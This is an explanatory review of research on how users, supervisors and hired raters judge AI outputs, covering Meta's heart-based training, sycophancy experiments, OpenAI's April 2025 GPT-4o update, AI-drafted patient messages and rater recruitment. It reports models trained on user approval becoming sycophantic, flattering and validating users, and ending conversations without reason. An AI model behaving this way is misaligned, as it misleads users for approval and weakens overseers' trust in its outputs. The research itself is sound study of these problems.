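The 28% rise amounts to about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. But the model's safety score fell, and annotators rated it less helpful. Helpfulness fell even though Han and colleagues found that heart and helpfulness scores generally rose together. They attribute the loss to training that had less room to improve helpfulness when it also optimized for hearts. By contrast, replies that scored well for hearts tended to score worse for safety.

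The goodbyes arose because users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts therefore reinforced saying goodbye. Both versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

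Other changes were closer to what users seemed to enjoy. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart-based reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. It was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. They recommend using the heart score in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

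### How much users favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on how people rate it, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

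Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. But the replies also made them more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats, and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

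The alternative in these experiments was a reply that disapproved of the participant, so the higher ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They asked 500 people to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. All three used the same underlying model. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

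People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective. A company that recorded only the choice would miss this distinction, and might train its model to be understanding while believing it was making the model more useful. Still, over 45% of people chose one of the other two chatbots, and all the conversations concerned personal problems, so the result may not carry over to tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

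In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants talk to one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt increasingly understood. Yet they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). A company that monitored only ratings of the chatbot would have missed this difference.

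*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports similar evidence from real conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a larger share of thumbs-up than the overall average. This could reflect who chooses to rate as well as what they like, but a company training on these ratings would receive the same skewed data either way.

These studies deal with personal advice or potentially harmful conversations, where agreement is often a mistake. In most conversations agreement may be appropriate, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three large collections of human choices. They used an LLM to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how far each response agreed with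 it. The LLM had matched human labels in about 92% of 299 test cases.

The researchers then calculated how often evaluators preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the table, a gap of zero means evaluators had no overall leaning towards agreement.

| Data set | Who made the choices | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
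|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the case that people reward flattery whenever they see it. The crowdworkers had the largest overall gap, so the results also don't support the idea that recipients always favour agreement more than hired raters do.

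But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the real users strongly preferred responses that took the user's side, while the crowdworkers preferred them only slightly and the international annotators tended to prefer responses that didn't. As the consequences of a claim went from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the real users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' roles may explain some of these differences. The data sets also contain different requests and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of role.

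Even a modest preference could matter in training. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable of two responses won about 59% of the time. If nothing else differed, the Bradley–Terry formula would score that response about 0.36 points higher, and training would favour more agreeable responses wherever the reward model detected them. Training can also amplify a preference. In Meta's experiment, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, but became almost four times as common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the choices they analysed, so the size of any such effect on agreement is unknown.

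Their other experiments show that a model can become more sycophantic without any user feedback. They trained a small model using an LLM judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers chose 20 qualities that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. A company that replaced user ratings with an LLM judge could still end up rewarding agreement if it wrote the judge's instructions carelessly.

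### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. The update included several changes, among them better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added the thumbs signal mentioned in the first section. OpenAI considered this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

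Before the release, users in the live trial liked the update. OpenAI judged such trials, known as A/B tests, by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update also generally did well on stored test sets, including those for behaviour. Some expert testers were uneasy, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and its safety tests focused mainly on what a malicious user could do with the model.

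OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its detailed explanation on 2 May.

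The live trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same kind of clicks that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would be expected to do well. The testers' opinions were vaguer, but the testers had not supplied the new training signal, and they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem once the update had reached everyone.

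In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with and without the thumbs signal, so readers can't tell from it how much the signal contributed. Meta's experiment is better evidence that user reactions by themselves can distort a model, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. But it measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, not sycophancy.

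OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, improve its other test sets and live trials, and give more weight to what staff find when they try a model by hand. It also promised to announce even small updates, explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers test a version before release. It had not expected so many people to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, and said this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

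In its most direct response to the April decision, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and users in a live trial were happy.

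## People who receive AI work and people who must approve it

A chatbot's user reads its answers directly, but in many workplaces someone else must approve what a model writes before it reaches the person it is for. Replies to patients are a useful case because researchers have studied the views of patients, the clinicians who sign the replies, and clinicians not involved in the exchange. Many health systems let patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft the answers. The patient is the recipient, and the clinician who edits and sends the draft is the supervisor.

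People who read AI drafts in surveys tend to like them, often more than replies that clinicians wrote. Clinicians who aren't treating the patients also rate the drafts fairly well, but clinicians answering their own patients have mostly ignored them. Most of these studies used different texts and asked different questions, so the results may not mean that patients and clinicians want different things.

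### What patients and laypeople prefer

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Respondents read invented exchanges on three topics: a prescription refill, a side effect, and a scan showing a possible cancer. For each topic, GPT-3.5 wrote one reply and physicians wrote another. The researchers randomly combined these replies with a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a clinician, or no label, so a respondent might see a physician's reply labelled as AI.

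On a 5-point scale, the AI replies scored higher than the physicians' replies by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Respondents said they were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI replies and 75.6% of the physicians' replies. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a clinician, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Naming a clinician made no significant difference compared with no label, perhaps because people assume a human author unless told otherwise.

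Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had actually written the reply, so the two effects can roughly be added. The AI's text raised a reply's score by 0.30 points relative to a physician's text, and an AI label lowered it by 0.13 points. An honestly labeled AI reply would therefore still score about 0.17 points above an honestly labeled physician's reply.

However, respondents were judging vignettes, not replies to their own messages. The comparison rests on only six replies, one from AI and one from a physician on each of three topics, so surveying more people could not correct for physicians who happened to write curtly. Physicians had also checked the AI replies for accuracy and made minimal changes, so the survey provides little evidence of how people would react to drafts containing mistakes.

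Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used 59 real patient messages. Six clinicians rated several sets of AI replies and the replies clinicians had originally sent for information quality and empathy. The researchers then showed 30 laypeople the original replies and those from the best-scoring AI system. Three laypeople rated their satisfaction with each reply, and the ratings averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the AI and 3.05 for the clinicians.

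This gap is three times the one at Duke, and the length of the replies may help explain it. The clinicians' replies, written during ordinary work, averaged 254 characters, or two or three sentences, while the AI replies averaged 1,471. Longer clinician replies satisfied people more, but the length of the AI replies had no detectable effect on satisfaction. The laypeople may have been objecting to how short the clinicians' replies were as much as admiring the AI's.

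Kim and colleagues also concluded that laypeople's satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of quality. The laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, whereas the clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest for quality and empathy. But satisfaction averaged 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so chance could easily have produced that order. The two groups also responded to different questions about the AI's answers. The laypeople had not sent the messages themselves, so they were third-party raters standing in for patients.

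### Clinicians who rate drafts but do not sign them

A physician who rates a draft reply to someone else's patient is trained to supervise that reply but isn't responsible for it. For *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 primary care physicians in New York to rate drafts in this way. Each physician read patients' messages paired with either a GPT-4 draft or the reply a health professional had sent, without knowing which.

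Across 344 ratings, the AI drafts scored higher than the human replies for communication (3.70 against 3.38 out of 5) and about the same for information (3.53 against 3.41). The physicians said they would rather start from the reply than from a blank page for 69% of the AI drafts and 65% of the human replies. Among the replies they marked down for communication, they objected to tone in 45% of the human replies and 11% of the AI drafts, and to wordiness in 18% of the human replies and 48% of the AI drafts. Physicians and laypeople thus seem to agree that the AI's tone is good, but physicians are more likely to object to its length.

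When two or more physicians rated the same reply, they agreed very little. On a scale that reads much like kappa, their agreement was 0.11 for information, 0.09 for communication and 0.01 for whether the draft was usable. Small and colleagues infer that drafting tools need to suit the individual physician, though they also suspect that their questions or instructions could have been clearer. Either way, one outside physician's opinion is almost no help in predicting whether another would use a draft.

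The researchers had also removed about a third of the messages they screened (199 of 576), because a rater could not have judged the reply without further information such as a test result. This was necessary for the ratings to make sense, but it excluded the messages on which a supervisor who knows the patient has the greatest advantage over an outsider.

Only 1.3% of the physicians the researchers emailed took part, and people who volunteer to rate AI drafts may be unusually interested in them.

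### Clinicians who answer their own patients

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, examines how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to their own patients. The study uses the record system's audit logs from October 2023 to August 2024, which cover more than 55,000 messages according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. When the system showed a draft, the professionals clicked to start from it 19.4% of the time. This share rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model.

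The two New York studies share several researchers, but outside physicians called 69% of drafts better than nothing, while working professionals used fewer than one in five. The drafts were not equivalent, because Small and colleagues had screened their messages and the instructions to the model changed over time. Raters also compared each draft with a blank page, whereas a clinician at work can paste in a template or type a single line, and may prefer either to a decent draft.

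Starting from a draft saved some time. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But the professionals passed over about four drafts for each one they used, and if they spent six seconds glancing at each of those, the 24-second saving would be gone. They may also have chosen drafts mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

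Evidence from elsewhere is similar. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of 122 physicians in San Diego, links access to drafts with more time reading messages, longer replies, and no less time replying. The physicians still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafting and reports good ratings in evaluations but low use in real pilots, where clinicians had to edit nearly every draft.

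Supervisors do not all want the same thing either. Mandal and colleagues found that physicians tended to use shorter drafts, while clinical support staff were more receptive to warmth. Both groups sign what they send, so their role as supervisors cannot explain the difference. It might come from their training (discussed in "Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs") or from the kinds of messages they handle.

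### How far drafts are from what clinicians would write

Click records show whether a clinician started from a draft, but not how much of the draft they kept. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the amount of editing without observing any actual edits. They used nearly all of their 146,000 conversations from a rural American health system as training data. The test sets contained 100 to 300 messages each.

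For each test message, the researchers had a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the model's draft. An LLM judge then went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. If M is the amount of matching content, A is what the clinician would need to add and D is what she would need to delete, the draft's score is

2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences and the clinician's own reply has five, two of which the draft already covers. She would delete eight sentences and add three, so the score is 4/(4 + 8 + 3), or about 0.27. The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. A small model the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. The researchers interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

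They also asked three clinicians to answer the same 40 messages and treated each one's reply as a draft for the others. These replies scored 0.24, so the best models came about as close to a clinician's own reply as a colleague did, which makes 0.26 look less like a failure of the models. The method is limited because it counts every difference from a clinician's own reply as work, even though she might gladly sign a colleague's reply that differs from hers. The score therefore reflects her writing habits and may greatly overstate the changes she would insist on.

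Some of the differences look important. Seegmiller and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how often replies contained various kinds of content. The comparison used three small models with no special instructions or training.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
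| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

Clinicians often asked for more information where the models went straight to an answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who felt constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

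A patient might well be more satisfied with the advice about diet because it answers her question. The clinician is more interested in finding out what is wrong than in giving a satisfying answer. This difference is probably the clearest reason in these studies for recipients and supervisors to disagree, but nobody showed patients both versions.

### Which studies compare the same texts

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Comparison between roles |
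|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | Patient committee members | Six replies to invented messages | No clinicians rated them |
| Kim and colleagues | Laypeople and outside clinicians | Replies to 59 real messages | Same texts, different questions |
| Small and colleagues | Outside physicians | AI and human replies to real messages | No patients rated them |
| Mandal and colleagues | Professionals answering their own messages | Drafts they could use or ignore | No patients rated them |
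| Seegmiller and colleagues | An LLM judge | Drafts against clinicians' own replies | No patients rated them |

Only Kim and colleagues had laypeople and clinicians judge the same replies, but the laypeople had not asked the questions and the clinicians did not have to sign the answers, so neither group held the role it represented. The contrast between happy patients and reluctant clinicians therefore comes mostly from comparing different texts from different systems. The contrast is suggestive because it recurs across hospitals, but a fair test would ask patients to rate the replies to their own messages and compare those ratings with what the signing clinician did to the same drafts.

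### Errors that supervisors approve

A company could treat an unedited draft as a good one if supervisors reliably caught errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

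The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent without edits. The difference between these figures suggests that physicians edited roughly another quarter of the faulty drafts without fixing the fault. An edit is therefore not good evidence that the supervisor found the fault.

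Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A reward model trained on these physicians' ratings, or on which drafts they left unedited, would learn that many of the faulty drafts were fine. Real drafts contain such faults too. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, which describes a 2024 study, reports that 7% of responses would have been unsafe if left unedited.

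The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since mistakes couldn't harm a real patient or lead to a lawsuit. It may also understate the problem, because physicians who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long day.

### Work that colleagues must repair

In an office, the person who asks a chatbot for a document is often not the person who has to use it. An employee may be very pleased with a generated report after glancing at it, then send it to a colleague who may spend the afternoon working out what it means. The colleague can't rate the report in the chatbot because only the employee was using it.

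BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Nolan (2025) reports in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that 40% said they had received some in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. Some respondents had received it from the people they managed (18%) or from their own managers (16%).

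Respondents said each piece took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee. About half saw the colleague who had sent it as less creative, capable and reliable than before.

All of this is self-reported. Respondents had to remember how long the repairs took and guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people may be quicker to suspect AI when the work is bad. The definition also covers only poor work, so the survey cannot show what share of AI-generated work is poor, or how often recipients were grateful for it. One of the two organisations behind the survey has a commercial interest in workplace problems. The survey is better evidence that many recipients are annoyed than of how much their annoyance costs.

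Still, it points to a gap in preference data. A developer that trains on users' reactions gets feedback from the employee who saved an hour but not from the colleague who lost two hours.

Software projects have a formal version of this handover. A programmer submits a change, automated tests run, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to accept it. The tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. The maintainer must also judge whether other people will understand the code, whether it repeats something the project already has, and whether she is willing to fix it in two years. If a developer trains a coding model on test results alone, the training data leaves out these judgments, and the model could get the highest score for code that a maintainer would reject.

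### Liability and the cost of correction

A supervisor takes the blame for errors in what she approves and gets little credit for what the recipient enjoys. The manager in the kettle shop, for example, will have to explain an unauthorised refund to head office, but nobody will thank her for a charming apology. These incentives should make supervisors stricter than recipients about promises and facts, and fairly indifferent to charm. In the survey of American physicians described in the first section, those advising a patient were less likely than those choosing for themselves to favour the treatment with the higher death rate. Fear of blame would produce this result, but so would a sense of duty, and the survey did not separate the two. None of the studies of drafted messages varied the supervisor's liability, so we don't know how much liability affects supervisors' judgments of those messages.

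Being responsible for errors does not always make it worthwhile to look for them. Suppose a share q of drafts contains a serious error, a careful reading catches a share d of those errors, and each missed error costs the shop L. A careful reading is worth q × d × L on average. If one draft in 20 contains an error, reading catches a third of them (about the rate in Biro's simulation), and each costs $40, the reading is worth about 67 cents. That equals one minute's pay for a manager who earns $40 an hour, so a longer reading costs more than it saves. If the model improves until only one draft in 100 contains an error, the limit falls to 12 seconds.

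The manager may therefore check better drafts less carefully. A company that counts approvals would see the approval rate rise, partly because the drafts had improved and partly because the manager had stopped reading them.

Correcting a draft also takes effort, so what a supervisor does with it doesn't always reflect what she thinks of it. She may send a wordy draft because trimming it isn't worth the trouble, or ignore an accurate one because her own reply would be a single line. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, told Dartmouth that editing three quarters of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guessed that a draft would substantially help clinicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. By his team's measure, the best drafts would still leave clinicians with about three quarters of the work.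 The researchers have not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing.

### Leniency when a rating affects pay

Supervisors also rate people, and they tend to rate them generously. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, collected published distributions of employees' ratings on five-point scales. In every distribution, at most 2% of employees received the lowest rating.

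Generous ratings could mean that most employees are good, so Rilke and Sliwka tested for leniency by drawing on an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. Each worker's supervisor saw the results for ten of the images and estimated the worker's overall score from 0 to 100. Some supervisors, chosen at random, learned that the worker's pay would rise by two cents for each point they gave. Given the same evidence, these supervisors rated workers 9.7 points higher on average than the other supervisors did, a difference worth about 19 cents to the worker.

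Supervisors have less reason to be lenient when rating a language model than when rating an employee, because the model has no wages to lose. Leniency is more likely when AI output reaches them as a colleague's work, because a low rating then also counts against the colleague. An organisation that uses managers' ratings of AI-assisted work to set bonuses should expect inflated scores.

In the experiment, supervisors were about equally generous to strong and weak workers. This leniency would not change a ranking if it applied to everyone, but it could sway a manager choosing between an employee's draft and one straight from a model.

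An LLM judge seems an obvious replacement when it has a clear standard to apply. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information as the human supervisors, and the standard was the percentage of images that the worker got right. The model's ratings were the same whether or not they set the worker's pay, and they were closer to the workers' true scores than the supervisors' ratings were. But when the researchers asked it to sort S&P 500 chief executives into fifths without giving it any performance data, it put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth. Rating most drafted messages is more like rating the chief executives than rating the typing task, because there is no true score to check against.

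### Anchoring on a draft or critique

People who start from someone else's judgment often stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A supervisor editing an AI's draft has usually read it before forming her own version, so she is susceptible to this effect.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that may show how the role of approving AI work affects people's judgments. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four researchers, acting as supervisors, checked the critique and scored the paper, which they could consult if they wished. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above. The conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

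Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique, with its long list of strengths and weaknesses, may have drawn the supervisors' scores towards the middle. But the trial involved only one paper and four supervisors, and no comparison group scored the paper without the critique, so the supervisors might have agreed anyway. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on the same critique, so the critique was compatible with more than one score. However, a model's judgement of its own critique may be a poor guide to how other readers would interpret it.

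All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased. If the scores did converge because of anchoring, anyone measuring agreement would have mistaken the anchoring for a more reliable process.

In San Diego, physicians with access to AI drafts sent longer replies, which is also consistent with anchoring because AI drafts are usually longer than what clinicians write unaided. Some physicians may have come to believe, after reading the drafts, that patients deserved a fuller answer. Others may just have left in sentences they would never have written.

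This makes edits hard to interpret as preference data. A clinician who starts from a draft will probably change less than she would object to if she had thought about the message first, so her edits understate her disagreement with the model. Comparing the draft with a reply she wrote independently, as Seegmiller and colleagues did, overstates it. A hospital could measure disagreement more accurately by having a few clinicians write their own reply first, then read the draft and mark only what they would refuse to send. It would have to pay for their time, because the drafts wouldn't save them any time on those messages.

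## Hired raters: selection, instructions and demographics

A customer knows what she wanted from a reply, and a manager knows the shop's policy. A contractor paid to compare two replies starts out knowing neither, so the developer has to choose suitable people and decide what they should look for. OpenAI and Anthropic described very different ways of doing this in 2022.

### How a developer builds a rater pool

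Developers usually recruit raters through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Mechanical Turk, or through companies that supply workers, such as Scale AI, and then test the applicants. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard measures: how often applicants agree with one another and how often they agree with experts. Applicants who share a misconception will do well on the first measure, so developers often want the second too. The "experts" may just be the developer's own researchers. The section "Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs" covers raters with training in the subject.

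Next, the developer writes guidelines that define qualities such as helpfulness and explain what to do when two of them conflict. In the cracked kettle example, raters need to know whether to prefer a warm reply that promises an unauthorised refund or a cooler one that follows the shop's policy. Guidelines can't cover every case, so raters also need somewhere to ask questions, preferably where their colleagues can see the answers.

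Finally, the developer checks the labels and discards some of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested their raters' attention with deliberate errors. Three raters checked whether each advice dilemma matched a statement from a psychological questionnaire, and their objections ruled out 8% of the items. When the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 items, the raters' objections ruled out 87, and the other 13 turned out to make sense anyway.

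That check works because a mismatched statement is a mistake. But a preference between two replies usually has no right answer, so removing raters who often disagree with the majority can exclude careful people with unusual tastes, just as filtering users' choices can.

### OpenAI's screened raters

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They wanted people who would notice harmful outputs and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Applicants did four things:

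1. They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several outputs for the same request, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

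The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, but this suggests that an applicant who disagreed with the researchers about as often as they disagreed with one another could fall short of 75%. This kind of screening selects people whose taste resembles the researchers'. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

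Each rater ranked four to nine outputs per request. This was much faster than showing pairs one at a time, because ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Customers wrote most of the requests, and raters had to infer what each customer wanted or skip the request if it was too unclear. The researchers note that a rater's guess might differ from what the customer meant. They stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use it, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether it contained violence.

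OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, a rater could still favour a slightly less truthful or harmless output if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters considered which output they would rather receive from an assistant. A model could therefore lose marks in testing for behaviour that its training had rewarded, even if the same person had judged both.

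The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test. If chance alone would give 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The groups may have judged outputs that differed in difficulty, and screening may have made raters more sensitive to harm, which agreement does not measure. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters.

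Ouyang and colleagues then divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on. So most of what the models learned applied across the pool. But everyone in the pool had passed the same screening, so this is weak evidence about how well the models would predict other people's choices.

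### Anthropic's looser approach

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. These paid raters were therefore also participants in the conversations they judged, though most presumably needed the answers only to do the job.

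Anthropic mainly hired prolific American workers from Mechanical Turk and judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by their agreement with its researchers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be good judges of responses. They mostly let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", hoping to get diverse data (quoted in Chalkidis, 2025, *Decoding Alignment*).

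Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, but it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred responses with broken web links. Links are easy to check, so the workers' choices are poor evidence about the accuracy of claims that take longer to verify.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports agreement of 63% for Anthropic's project and 76% for OpenAI's, although OpenAI's own figure for the screened InstructGPT raters is 72.6%. Anthropic's agreement could be this much lower because its instructions were looser or because its pairs of responses were closer in quality.

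*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines the freedom raters have when two principles conflict. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater might want the most accurate answer, another might want the model to refer the user to a doctor, and a third might want it to calm the user down. They would choose different replies, and the data would record their choices but not their reasons. The paper analysed Anthropic's published data and another safety data set, and concluded that raters had excessive freedom and frequently used it arbitrarily. Some choices may look arbitrary only because the rater's reason was missing from the researchers' list of principles.

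Detailed guidelines would reduce this freedom by letting the developer settle more of the conflicts. The section "Arguments over whose judgment should count" covers the moral question of whether raters or the developer should settle them.

### Who the raters were

Both companies surveyed their raters. Ouyang and colleagues published OpenAI's results, and the figures for Anthropic come from Chalkidis.

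| | OpenAI's InstructGPT raters | Anthropic's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries | All based in the United States |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White (people could choose more than one) | 68% White |
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other | Almost equal numbers of men and women |
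| Age | 74% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 89% with an undergraduate or master's degree | Over 70% with an undergraduate or master's degree |

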